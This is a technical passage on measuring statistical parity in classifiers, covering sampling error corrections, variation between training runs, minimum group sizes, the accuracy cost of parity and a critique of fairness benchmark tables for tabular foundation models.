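Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, used simulations to test six measures of differences between groups, including the largest rate minus the smallest and the ratio of the two. They divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups, and all six measures exaggerated the true differences. An audit could therefore find more disparity by language than by age just because the data contain more languages than age bands.

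For one of the six, the variance of the groups' rates, they derived a correction. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the mean of the groups' squared standard errors, so an analyst can subtract that mean. With two groups, the correction reduces to

corrected SPD² = observed SPD² − SE²

In the example, the correction reduces an observed gap of 0.10 to √(0.010 − 0.005), or about 0.07. It reduces a gap of 0.06 to zero, because Lum and colleagues replace negative variances with zero. With more than two groups, the corrected variance measures the overall spread, so it doesn't correct the largest-minus-smallest gap that Fairlearn reports or identify the group that does worst.

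Confidence intervals for these summaries need a correction too. Analysts often use the bootstrap, which draws many new test sets at random from the existing one, with replacement, and records how much the figure varies. The existing test set already contains random variation, and each redraw adds more. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true rates, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 repetitions, the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance never contained zero, and neither did intervals that corrected for only one of the two sources of random variation. Intervals that corrected for both contained zero more than 99% of the time.

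They also trained a model on the Adult dataset and compared five racial groups and eight age groups, the smallest of which made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals indicated differences in true positive rate by both race and age, but after correction both intervals included zero. The correction mattered less for selection rates.

### Variation between training runs

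The standard error describes one trained classifier. If the developer retrains it with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random steps in training) or a different sample of training data, the new classifier may make different decisions about the same test set. A new split into training and test data changes both the classifier and the people in the test set.

Uncertainty from random seeds and uncertainty from sample size can differ greatly. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports on an early warning system run with 20 seeds. The rate of positive predictions for the 42 people of unknown gender was 45.2% every time, but the 95% interval for a rate measured on 42 people is still about ±15 percentage points, because running more seeds does not add people to the group.

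In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Strobel and colleagues (2023) found that fairness measures for neural networks varied widely from one training run to the next. They traced most of the variation to the order in which the network processed the training data, and found that predictions for under-represented groups were the most volatile.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied the effect of changing the training data. They split each dataset into training and test data, drew 101 random resamples of the training data, trained a model on each and ran all 101 models on the same test set. They repeated this for ten splits of several datasets, including COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and US mortgage applications.

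For each person, the researchers calculated the probability that two of the models agree, called self-consistency. It is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, about half the COMPAS defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one close to 0.5. For that last group, the prediction depended almost entirely on which model the researchers happened to train.

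Cooper and colleagues also concluded that most benchmarks are "close-to-fair" when one averages over many models, even before anyone tries to make them fairer. Individual models had error gaps in both directions, which largely cancelled out. But this conclusion is about errors, and the gap in selection rates did not disappear. These are the averages for logistic regression on COMPAS:

| | Non-white defendants | White defendants | Gap, in points |
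| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted to reoffend | 45.3% | 30.8% | 14.5 |
| Wrongly predicted to reoffend, as a share of the whole group | 14.7% | 12.6% | 2.1 |
| The same, as a share of those who did not reoffend | 29% | 21% | 8 |
| Wrongly predicted not to reoffend, as a share of the whole group | 18.3% | 20.7% | −2.4 |
| The same, as a share of those who reoffended | 37% | 53% | −16 |

Cooper and colleagues publish the second and fourth rows as false positive and false negative rates. Those two rows add up to the total error rate, so they are shares of the whole group. The third and fifth rows, calculated from the published figures, use the usual definitions, which divide by the number of people with the relevant label. By those definitions, the average model on COMPAS is not close to satisfying equalised odds. This does not affect the finding that many individual predictions are arbitrary.

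On Adult, the average gap in selection rates was between 18 and 20 points for all three types of model. The spread across splits is harder to determine from the paper. For COMPAS, the appendix reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points for the 14.5-point gap, but that is the difference between the standard deviations of the two groups' selection rates, 1.5 and 1.2. If the two rates vary independently, the gap's standard deviation is about 1.9 points.

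Results on German Credit were much less stable. Cooper and colleagues removed everyone with the ambiguous code for sex and marital status, which left 690 people. The average gap in selection rates was 8.8 points for logistic regression, 3.9 for random forests and 0.3 for single decision trees. Even after training 1,001,000 models, they judged the dataset too small to support reliable conclusions. The removal also left only single women and men who were not single, so the comparison mixes sex with marital status.

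One remedy for arbitrary predictions is to combine the models and make no prediction when too many of them disagree. This can increase the disparity among the people who do get a prediction. With random forests on COMPAS, one version of this method made no prediction for about 54% of defendants. The gap in selection rates among the rest was 24.3 percentage points, compared with 13.0 for the individual models.

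### What later studies add

More recent work suggests that variation between runs matters mostly for small test sets and for results close to a threshold. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), differences between seeds were small compared with differences between methods on every dataset except one, which had only 400 test rows. On Adult, lowering the cut-off that turned scores into decisions from 0.5 to 0.22 raised the parity gap from 0.24 to 0.40, while the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.03.

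Zhang and Chu changed only how the computer ran the trained models, for example by rounding numbers more coarsely. They counted a parity or equalised odds gap as a pass if it was 0.05 or less. Slight changes in rounding altered very few decisions and no pass-or-fail verdicts in their main tests. The coarser formats that companies use to cut the cost of running models changed six of the 17 verdicts whose sampling interval contained 0.05, and none of the other 43.

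In a test of a larger language model that predicted employment, a coarser format reduced the gap between men and women from 0.057 to 0.042, which moved the model from failing the 0.05 limit to passing it. The interval for the original gap was 0.043 to 0.070, so the data were never enough to show which side of the limit the model was on. The coarser version also selected 54% of people instead of 45%. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number, the coarser version's gap was 0.054 and it failed too. The sampling interval usually indicated which verdicts were fragile, but at a different cut-off, one equalised odds verdict changed even though its interval excluded 0.05.

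A developer comparing two methods needs to know how much each varies between runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, requires a difference of at least 2.77 standard deviations between two models trained once each. If the SPD had a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, two methods would have to differ by about 0.055. The study estimates that a reliable comparison takes from one to 94 runs per model, depending on the groups and the measure, but these numbers are based on six runs and reported as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

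### How small can a group be?

Finer groups can reveal disparities that broad ones hide, but each contains fewer people, so the SPD is less precise. If a classifier selects half of the 2,000 people in a test set, the 95% interval for the SPD between two equal groups is ±0.04. If the same people form 40 equal groups, such as five races by eight age bands, the interval for any two of them is ±0.20. That is precise enough to detect the gap of 0.6 between women of different racial groups in the earlier loan example, but not a gap of 0.1.

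Researchers set very different minimum group sizes. Zhang and Chu required 100 test records per group. Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald (2023), in *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*, used only datasets with more than 1,000 people from the unprivileged group in the test data. With selection rates of 50%, two groups of 100 give an interval of ±0.14 and two groups of 1,000 give ±0.04. The right minimum depends on how large a gap would matter. A strict minimum can exclude small groups, which Lum and colleagues warn can further marginalise the people in them.

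*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method for small groups instead of excluding them. It compares each group with everyone else and counts the people selected and refused on each side. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a standard large-sample interval. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a prior assumption about the rates. The example with 60 and 140 people would need the Bayesian interval, because only about 18 members of the smaller group are refused.

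The large-sample formula fails badly for tiny groups. If a classifier rejects all three members of a group, the group's estimated selection rate is zero and so is its contribution to the standard error, even though three people are too few to establish the rate. With the flat prior that Ferrara and colleagues use by default, the 95% interval for the group's rate runs from about 1% to 60%.

Some groups are too small for a test to detect discrimination, even if the classifier rejects every member. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a classifier rejects half of all people, at least nine members of a group of ten must be rejected for the difference to be statistically significant. If it rejects 90% of all people, even a group whose members are all rejected must have at least 35 members, because a smaller group could easily have no successful members by chance.

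Ferrara and colleagues also compared their test with a fixed threshold of 0.1 over 20 random splits of COMPAS and Adult. For one small group in COMPAS, the threshold indicated unfairness in about half the splits, and their test in none. They count this consistency as an advantage, but a test that can rarely detect a gap will also be consistent. In a large group, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. Reporting the interval avoids both problems because it shows which gaps the data rule out.

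### Getting more from the same data

Comparing two classifiers' decisions person by person is much more precise than comparing their SPDs as if they came from separate test sets. *Differential Parity* (Yu, Xi and Shetty, 2026) found that a test based on the difference between two decisions for each person missed fewer real biases than one based on group averages. Suppose two classifiers in the example with 60 and 140 people disagree about 5% of each group, equally often in each direction. The interval for the difference between their SPDs is about ±0.07. Treating the results as separate would give about ±0.20.

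Splitting the data repeatedly shows how much a result depends on any one split, and can also let the developer test on more people. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn, after training on the other four. With 300 people in one group and 700 in the other, everyone gets a test prediction, and the interval narrows from ±0.14 to roughly ±0.06. Because five different classifiers made the predictions, the result describes the training method rather than any one classifier.

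A thousand splits of the same table still contain the same 300 people, so their results are not independent. Dividing the standard deviation across splits by the square root of their number ignores this and would make the result look almost exact. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) proposes a Bayesian method that allows for the dependence when comparing two algorithms. Its estimate of the dependence is most accurate for small datasets, where it matters most, but can be too slow to compute for very large ones.

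Pooling makes the estimate for a small group more precise by using data from other groups. If a classifier selects two of the ten people in a small group and 70% of everyone else, an analyst could add ten imaginary people selected at the general rate. The estimate rises from 20% to (2 + 7)/20 = 45%. This is more accurate if the low rate was due to chance, but if the classifier really selects only 20% of the group, pooling hides half the disparity. An analyst who pools should therefore also publish the raw counts.

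None of these methods can correct for a test set that doesn't represent the population. Zhang and Chu's intervals describe the people in the benchmark data. When Zhang and Chu weighted the census records to match California's population, four of 96 verdicts changed, although the models and their predictions were the same.

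## Must a classifier lose accuracy to reach parity?

If two groups have different base rates, a perfectly accurate classifier must make some mistakes to reach parity. Real classifiers already make many mistakes, so reaching parity may reduce their accuracy much less. In several experiments on the Adult data, researchers removed most of the gap between women's and men's selection rates, and accuracy fell by one to four percentage points.

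### The fewest errors that parity allows

Zhao and Gordon's *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* gives a lower limit on the errors. If every prediction were correct, a group's selection rate would equal its base rate. Each wrong prediction changes the number of people selected by one, so the two rates can't differ by more than the group's error rate, the share of its members whom the classifier gets wrong.

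By the triangle inequality, a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The direct route here runs from one group's base rate to the other's, and the detour passes through both selection rates:

|base rate of a − base rate of b| ≤ |base rate of a − selection rate of a| + |SPD| + |selection rate of b − base rate of b|

Replacing the first and last terms on the right with the error rates, which are at least as large, gives

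error rate of a + error rate of b ≥ |base-rate gap| − |SPD|

At exact parity on the Adult dataset, the classifier's error rates for women and men must add up to at least 0.199. An error rate of 0.199 means about 2,920 errors if it applies only to women, but about 6,070 if it applies only to men, because the dataset contains twice as many men. A classifier at parity therefore makes errors in at least about 2,920 cases, or 6.5% of the total, so its accuracy cannot exceed 93.5%. If the developer accepts an SPD of 0.05, the maximum accuracy rises to 95.2%.

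A classifier with perfect knowledge of the labels could reach parity in several ways:

| Change to the perfect classifier | Women selected | Men selected | Errors | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Select more women | 4,592 | 9,539 | 2,923 | 93.5% |
| Keep the total at 11,208 | 3,642 | 7,566 | 3,946 | 91.3% |
| Select fewer men | 1,669 | 3,467 | 6,072 | 86.6% |

The limit also means that, at parity, at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the base-rate gap. On Adult, that minimum is 9.9%. High overall accuracy can hide a large error rate in a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the data and the base-rate gap is 0.40, a classifier could reach parity with an overall accuracy of 98% and still misclassify 40% of that group.

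### Why the limit rarely matters in practice

The invented Adult classifier makes 6,808 errors, more than twice the minimum for parity. Its error rates of 7.3% for women and 18.8% for men add up to 26.1%, which is also above the 19.9% minimum for parity. The limit therefore doesn't rule out a classifier with the same accuracy and an SPD of zero, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can build one from the available columns.

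Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network classifier on Adult alongside an adversary, a small network that predicts each person's sex from the classifier's internal representation of that person. They penalised the classifier when the adversary succeeded, and varied the weight of this penalty. The last column below applies their formula to the base rates they report. The parity gap is the absolute value of the SPD.

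| Weight of the penalty | Parity gap | Overall error rate | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Lowest possible sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.189 | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.169 |

Raising the penalty weight from 0 to 5 increased the lowest possible sum by 0.157, but the actual sum by only 0.020. Most of the gap disappeared, and accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and reduced the gap by only 0.004. A poorly chosen weight can therefore make parity appear to require a much larger loss of accuracy than it does.

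### Separate cut-offs and the accuracy-parity curve

The price of parity depends mostly on how sure the classifier is about the people whose decisions change. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups and knows everyone's chance of repaying:

| Chance of repaying | 90% | 70% | 55% | 45% | 30% | 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
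| Group B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

The most accurate rule is to approve everyone with a chance of at least 50%. If the lender approves somebody with a 45% chance instead of refusing them, the probability of a correct decision falls from 55% to 45%, so ten such changes cost one correct decision on average. Ten changes for people with a 30% chance cost four. The lender can narrow the gap by raising the cut-off for group A and lowering it for group B:

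| Cut-off for A | Cut-off for B | A approved | B approved | Parity gap | Expected accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 60 | 30 | 0.30 | 77.0% |
| 55% | 45% | 60 | 40 | 0.20 | 76.5% |
| 60% | 40% | 50 | 40 | 0.10 | 76.0% |
| 70% | 30% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 74.0% |

Accuracy falls slowly at first as the gap shrinks, then faster. Removing the first 0.20 of the gap lowers accuracy by one percentage point, and removing the last 0.10 lowers it by two.

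Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, prove that cut-offs of this kind are the best possible. For any limit on the SPD, the most accurate classifier compares each person's probability of a favourable label with a cut-off for that person's group. Their formula implies that the smaller group's cut-off should move further, because changing one decision has more effect on that group's selection rate. On Adult, the women's cut-off would move about twice as far as the men's. They also prove that the curve never flattens as the gap closes. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the result on cut-offs to several sensitive attributes at once.

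The developer can trace the whole curve without retraining, since only the cut-offs change. But this requires good probability estimates, and the lender must know each applicant's group when making the decision. If the group is unknown, Menon and Williamson replace it with an estimated probability of membership, so that the cut-off rises for people who probably belong to the favoured group.

Their analysis also shows that parity does not lower accuracy if the most accurate classifier already meets the limit on the SPD. Otherwise, the loss is small if the people whose decisions change are near the cut-off, or if the columns that predict the label reveal little about the group. In one of their examples, a single column x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the label is favourable when x is above 0, and a person belongs to the favoured group when x is above t. If t is 0, group and label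 are identical, and exact parity lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%. If t is 0.5, accuracy falls only to 83%, partly because the favoured group is smaller.

Developers can also change the training data or procedure. *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) compared 18 variants of fair classification methods. Methods that adjust a finished classifier's predictions were generally the fastest and were less affected by errors in the training data. Methods that change the training data or procedure offered more control over the balance between accuracy and fairness, but often missed their fairness target when the data contained errors.

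One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and parity and better on at least one. None of the four rules in the lending example dominates another, so choosing among them means deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. The third rule would dominate a model with 75% accuracy and a gap of 0.20, so someone who cared only about accuracy and parity would have no reason to use that model.

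### Comparing classifiers that select the same number of people

A point on the curve can also move because the lender approves fewer people overall. If the lender raised the cut-off to 80% for everyone, it would approve 30 people from group A and 10 from group B. The gap would fall from 0.30 to 0.20, but applicants from B would have a third of A's chance of approval instead of half.

In *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, Žliobaitė (2015) trained one logistic regression on the Adult dataset and varied only its cut-off. Both accuracy and the SPD changed, although the model still ranked people in the same order. Differences in accuracy and SPD between classifiers can therefore result from how many people each one selects. The simplest solution is to choose cut-offs so that every classifier selects the same share of people before comparing their accuracy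 and SPD.

Where the shares differ, Žliobaitė suggests adjusting both measures. For accuracy, Cohen's kappa shows how far a classifier improves on random decisions made at the same overall selection rate:

kappa = (accuracy − random accuracy) / (1 − random accuracy)

For the gap, Žliobaitė divides the SPD by the largest value possible at that overall rate, which occurs when the classifier selects everyone in the favoured group before anyone else. If π is the overall selection rate and α is the favoured group's share of the people, then

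largest possible SPD = min(π/α, (1 − π)/(1 − α))

The invented Adult classifier selects 19.2% of people, which limits its SPD to at most 0.285. Its actual SPD of 0.174 is 61% of that maximum, while the gap in the labels is 54% of its own maximum. By this measure the classifier increases the disparity, although its SPD is smaller than the base-rate gap. The ratio of selection rates led to the same conclusion earlier because, whenever π is below α, the adjusted gap depends only on that ratio and the sizes of the groups.

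The adjustment can change how large the difference between two models looks. In Žliobaitė's experiments without the sex column, naive Bayes had a gap of 0.109 and selected 14.4% of people, while logistic regression had a gap of 0.176 and selected 20.1%. After adjustment, the gaps were 51% and 60% of their maximums. Much of naive Bayes's apparent advantage therefore came from selecting fewer people.

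### What it costs to reduce the gap

Žliobaitė also tested "massaging", a method that changes some training labels. It gave unfavourable labels to the lowest-ranked men who had favourable ones, and favourable labels to the same number of the highest-ranked women who had unfavourable ones. The swaps equalised the base rates in the training data but left the test data unchanged.

More recent experiments use tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables. Given example rows with known labels from a new table, they predict the missing labels with little or no further training. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* compares three ways of changing the examples, using eight datasets. The most successful kept only people whose group was hard to guess from the other columns, so that the examples revealed less about how group and label were connected.

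On income data from Alabama, with gender as the sensitive attribute, this method reduced the TabPFN model's gap from 14.2 to 8.9 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 80.8% to 80.1%. Balancing the number of men and women among the examples barely changed the gap.

The third method removed the linear correlation between gender and each of the other columns, but increased the gap to 26.8 points. The adjustment left traces from which the model could infer everyone's gender with 100% accuracy. When the researchers adjusted only the examples and not the test rows, the gap fell below its original level. There was little room for improvement where the gap was already small. On public health insurance, keeping only the hard-to-guess people lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 81.6%, and the gap rose from 1.8 to 2.1 points.

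Results on Adult are available for several methods:

| Method | Parity gap before and after | Accuracy before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversary with a weight of 5 (Zhao and Gordon) | 0.189 → 0.032 | 84.3% → 83.4% |
| Massaging, logistic regression (Žliobaitė) | 0.176 → 0.069 | 84.9% → 83.5% |
| Massaging, decision tree (Žliobaitė) | 0.179 → 0.061 | 85.0% → 83.5% |
| Hard-to-guess examples, TabPFN (*Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*) | 0.170 → 0.055 | 85.7% → 82.1% |

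The newest method started with the most accurate model but produced the least accurate one. The adversarial network dominates the TabPFN version, and the massaged tree dominates the massaged logistic regression. In every other pair, neither model dominates.

The TabPFN researchers say their method loses accuracy mostly because it discards examples. A developer who reached parity without discarding examples might avoid most of that loss.

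Higher accuracy does not by itself reduce the parity gap. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026) evaluated TabPFN on four datasets without trying to make it fairer. On data from 303 heart patients, logistic regression had an accuracy of 84% and a fine-tuned TabPFN had 99%. For the first of two sensitive attributes, the parity gap rose from 0.23 to 0.35, while the equalised odds difference fell from 0.20 to 0.03. As a classifier approaches perfect accuracy, its equalised odds difference approaches zero, but its parity gap approaches the difference between the groups' base rates. With so few patients, though, the 95% interval for a gap would be roughly ±0.11 even if all of them were test cases.

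Better data can sometimes improve both accuracy and parity. Liu and colleagues simulated a biased sample of the Adult dataset by removing 70% of a subgroup of women who worked long hours. With an unbiased sample of the same size, TabPFN had an accuracy of 86% and an average parity gap of 0.16 for race and sex. With the biased sample, its accuracy fell to 81% and the gap rose to 0.23. On a dataset of law students, however, the biased sample gave the smaller gap.

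*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* describes FairTFM, a model pretrained for parity. The researchers generated 300,000 synthetic tables and randomly chose one column in each as the sensitive attribute. Training penalised the model when its internal representation revealed that attribute, as in Zhao and Gordon's experiment. A user marks the sensitive column in the examples and doesn't need to retrain the model.

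On the 120 tasks (five problems, three attributes and eight states), the average gap was 0.121 for TabPFN 2.5 and between 0.059 and 0.077 for the final versions of FairTFM. Accuracy was 77.0% for TabPFN 2.5 and between 68.8% and 72.9% for FairTFM. The researchers also tested 12 tasks from other datasets:

| Model | Parity gap | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFN 2.5 | 0.097 | 79.3% |
| XGBoost, a standard tree-based method | 0.100 | 78.0% |
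| XGBoost trained with a limit on the gap | 0.062 | 77.7% |
| FairTFM, penalty weight 0.1 | 0.052 | 75.3% |
| FairTFM, penalty weight 0.7 | 0.049 | 75.2% |
| FairTFM, penalty weight 10 | 0.021 | 73.4% |
| FairTFM, penalty weight 25 | 0.011 | 70.8% |

FairTFM's parity gap was 46% to 89% smaller than TabPFN 2.5's, and its accuracy was 5% to 11% lower, or 4.0 to 8.5 percentage points. Some of that accuracy loss comes from FairTFM's much simpler base model, not from the parity penalty. On ten tasks, the same base model without the penalty had about the same accuracy as FairTFM with a penalty weight of 0.7, but a larger gap. The accuracy loss from the penalty is clearer at higher weights. Raising the weight from 0.7 to 25 reduced the gap by 0.038 and accuracy by 4.4 percentage points.

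XGBoost with a limit on the gap lost only 0.3 points of accuracy, but that result is hard to interpret. The researchers tried 11 limits and reported the one with the smallest gap. Even the loosest limit, which should have allowed almost any gap, gave a gap of 0.066, so something other than the limit seems to have reduced it. Also, one of the 12 tasks compares men and women in German Credit, which does not record sex.

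The researchers state that FairTFM dominates FairPFN, an earlier model pretrained for a causal definition of fairness. For parity on the 120 tasks, this is true only of FairTFM versions saved earlier in training. FairPFN had a smaller gap (0.043 against 0.059) and higher accuracy (69.0% against 68.8%) than the final FairTFM with a weight of 25. The researchers acknowledge that choosing an earlier version fairly would require separate validation data.

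### When the accuracy figure is wrong

All these accuracy losses are measured against labels assumed to be correct. In the earlier reoffending example, a classifier that correctly identified every reoffender would reach parity, but its measured accuracy would be only 85% if the two groups were the same size. The limit on errors still holds, but here the decisions counted as errors are correct.

In 2019, Wick and co-authors tested whether fairness, measured by selection rates, requires a loss of accuracy. *How to be fair?* (2024) recounts that they added increasing amounts of bias to a dataset and evaluated models against both the fair and the biased versions. They concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness is a false notion. The experiment supports this for biased labels, but most of the fairness methods they tested failed when the bias lay in who was included in the data.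 The experiment also started from data known to be fair, whereas a developer with real records seldom knows what the unbiased labels would be.

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa et al., 2020) challenges the belief that fairness must reduce accuracy in high-stakes public decisions. But it measures fairness by the gap in true positive rates, known as the equal opportunity difference. A perfect classifier has no such gap, whatever the base rates, so Zhao and Gordon's limit does not apply. Small accuracy losses under equal opportunity are therefore weak evidence that parity would require only small losses in the same programmes.

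### Reaching parity by making people worse off

SPD is zero when two groups do equally well and also when they do equally badly. A lender could reach parity by refusing more people from the favoured group and giving nothing to anyone else. This is known as levelling down, and the objection to it is that it harms some people without helping others. The lender in the earlier example could reach parity in any of these ways:

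| A approved | B approved | Total loans | Expected accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 60 | 120 | 70.5% |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 74.0% |
| 40 | 40 | 80 | 74.0% |
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 72.5% |

Choosing between options by their accuracy does not prevent levelling down. The second and third options are equally accurate, although one provides 20 more loans. The option in the last row, which levels down completely, is more accurate than the first option, in which nobody loses a loan.

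Žliobaitė's analysis shows that when the favoured group is the smaller one, a perfect classifier would lose the least accuracy by levelling down. Of the two largest groups in COMPAS, white defendants are both the favoured group and the smaller one. Equalising the two groups' rates would require wrongly labelling about 280 white defendants as future reoffenders, or about 420 Black defendants as safe to release. A developer who cared only about accuracy and parity would choose to mislabel the white defendants.

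One reply is that a developer can avoid levelling down by requiring that neither group's selection rate falls. In the lending example, reaching parity this way lowers accuracy by 6.5 percentage points instead of three, and it means lending to ten people, nine of whom will probably default. These loans may not benefit the borrowers either.

The objection is also weaker when the number of places is fixed, as with jobs or university admissions, because every place one person loses goes to somebody else. Another reply is that the favoured group may owe its high rate to past favouritism. If so, lowering the rate removes an advantage its members should not have had. That may justify some losses, but when nobody else gains, it is a poor reason to refuse loans to people who would repay them.

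Levelling down is easy to detect if researchers publish both groups' selection rates before and after an intervention. Readers can calculate these rates from Žliobaitė's overall rates and gaps. Massaging raised the logistic regression's selection rate for women from about 8% to 17%, while the rate for men fell from 26% to 24%. With the decision tree, the rate for women rose from about 8% to 19% and the rate for men stayed near 25%. The gaps therefore narrowed mostly because the classifiers selected more women. The published tables for FairTFM do not include selection rates, so readers cannot tell whether its smaller gaps came from selecting more people in one group or fewer in the other.

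## How should accuracy and parity be read together in a benchmark table?

A table of accuracy and fairness gaps can make a classifier look fair when it has barely learned to predict. Tanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) provide an example with TabTune, an open-source Python library that brings together several tabular foundation models. They tested the models' accuracy on general benchmarks, then measured fairness on datasets with sensitive attributes.

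The fairness table has 30 rows, each pairing a model with one of five ways of using it. An untuned model receives the training data as examples, and its weights stay unchanged. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights to fit the training data. Meta-learning also adjusts the weights, but it repeatedly splits the training data into labelled examples and questions, which resembles how the model is normally used. The other two methods are versions of full fine-tuning and meta-learning that use less computation because they train only small added components.

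Each row gives averages over several datasets. The gaps are absolute values, so they don't show which group did worse. Weighted F1 is the F1 score for each label, averaged in proportion to how common the labels are. These are six of the rows:

| Model and method | SPD | Equalised odds difference | Equal opportunity difference | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mitra, untuned | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.098 | 69.0% | 0.585 |
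| Mitra, meta-learning | 0.259 | 0.275 | 0.330 | 79.7% | 0.755 |
| TabICL, untuned | 0.290 | 0.317 | 0.328 | 87.4% | 0.868 |
| TabICL, full fine-tuning | 0.055 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 45.8% | 0.363 |
| OrionBiX, untuned | 0.333 | 0.270 | 0.286 | 87.8% | 0.873 |
| OrionBiX, meta-learning | 0.202 | 0.162 | 0.201 | 87.4% | 0.869 |

### Did Mitra learn anything?

Tanna and colleagues describe Mitra as trading accuracy for the lowest bias of any untuned model. A simpler explanation is that Mitra gave almost everyone in a dataset the same prediction, since a constant classifier's predictions don't differ between groups.

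The weighted F1 score provides a check. If a constant classifier is correct for a share a of the people, its F1 is 2a/(1 + a) for the label it predicts and zero for the other label. Therefore

weighted F1 = 2a² / (1 + a)

For an accuracy of 0.69, the formula gives a weighted F1 of 0.56, slightly below Mitra's 0.585. But the formula applies to a single dataset, and averaging over several raises the result. If constant predictions were correct for 46% of one dataset and 92% of another, the average accuracy would be 0.69 and the average weighted F1 would be 0.586.

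Mitra's scores after full fine-tuning are similar. Its SPD was 0.016, and its weighted F1 was 0.628, compared with 0.612 from the formula. With the less resource-intensive version of full fine-tuning, its SPD was 0.003 and its weighted F1 was 0.603, compared with 0.594 from the formula.

Mitra's results on the three general benchmark suites also suggest that the untuned model wasn't working properly. Its accuracy was between 32% and 39%, while the other untuned foundation models reached 83% to 88%. Tanna and colleagues list default settings that give Mitra only two layers, so the library may not have run the model as its developers intended. When meta-learning raised Mitra's accuracy on the fairness datasets to 79.7%, its SPD, which had been small, rose to 0.259.

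The predictions can't have been constant on every dataset, because the equal opportunity difference would then be zero instead of 0.098. But a few predictions can produce a large gap in true positive rate if a group has few members with a favourable label. With the lower-compute version of full fine-tuning, the equal opportunity difference averaged 0.074 across the nine datasets. A gap of two-thirds on one dataset and no gap on the other eight would produce that average.

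All of this is an inference from averages. The balanced accuracy on each dataset would show whether the predictions were constant, because constant predictions score 0.5.

### A small gap with large errors

Full fine-tuning reduced TabICL's SPD from 0.290 to 0.055. Tanna and colleagues call this a striking gain in fairness, but they also point out the loss of accuracy. The equalised odds difference hardly changed. Accuracy fell to 45.8%, so if every dataset had two labels, reversing all the predictions would raise it to 54.2%.

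Constant prediction can't explain this row, because the error rates still differ greatly between groups. A milder version of Yeom and Tschantz's example, in which the groups have parity despite unequal errors, comes much closer to explaining it. Suppose two groups are the same size, and half of each group has a favourable label.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positive rate | 62% | 30% |
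| False positive rate | 38% | 70% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 30% |

The SPD is zero, both error rates differ by 0.32 between the groups, and the overall accuracy is 46%. In group B, people with an unfavourable label are more than twice as likely to get the favourable outcome as people with a favourable label. TabICL's averages, including its SPD of 0.055, are compatible with this pattern, although they don't show that it occurred on any particular dataset.

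### Is the trade-off fundamental?

Tanna and colleagues conclude that their results confirm a "fundamental accuracy–equity trade-off". Accuracy and SPD rise together over all 30 rows, with a correlation of about 0.77. But most of that correlation comes from 11 rows with accuracies between 46% and 81%, five of which are Mitra's. The other 19 rows have accuracies between 85% and 88% and SPDs between 0.202 and 0.338, with a correlation of only about 0.3. The rows also aren't independent, since the same models and datasets recur.

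OrionBiX after meta-learning is the best evidence against a fixed trade-off between accuracy and parity. Its SPD was 0.131 lower than the untuned version's, while its accuracy was only 0.4 percentage points lower. It matched untuned TabICL's accuracy to four decimal places, with an SPD 0.088 lower. It matches or beats 14 of the other 18 rows in the accurate group on both accuracy and SPD.

A version of meta-learning that uses fewer computing resources gave OrionBiX almost the same accuracy, but an SPD of 0.315. This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because Tanna and colleagues used fixed random seeds and reported no intervals for the fairness figures. They were also partly testing their own work, since they developed OrionBiX and a related model, OrionMSP.

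The paper names OrionMSP and TabPFN as having the best balance of fairness and accuracy, which is odd because untuned OrionMSP has the largest statistical parity difference of all 30 rows, at 0.338. After meta-learning, OrionBiX is more accurate than OrionMSP and has smaller gaps on all three fairness measures.

The paper also praises TabPFN for staying stable under every method. However, TabPFN's rows for full fine-tuning and meta-learning are identical in all five columns, although the two methods gave different accuracies on the general benchmarks. Tuning may have had no effect on the fairness datasets, or someone may have copied a row by mistake, so the identical rows are poor evidence of stability. The separate calibration table also repeats every full fine-tuning and meta-learning figure for the versions that need less compute.

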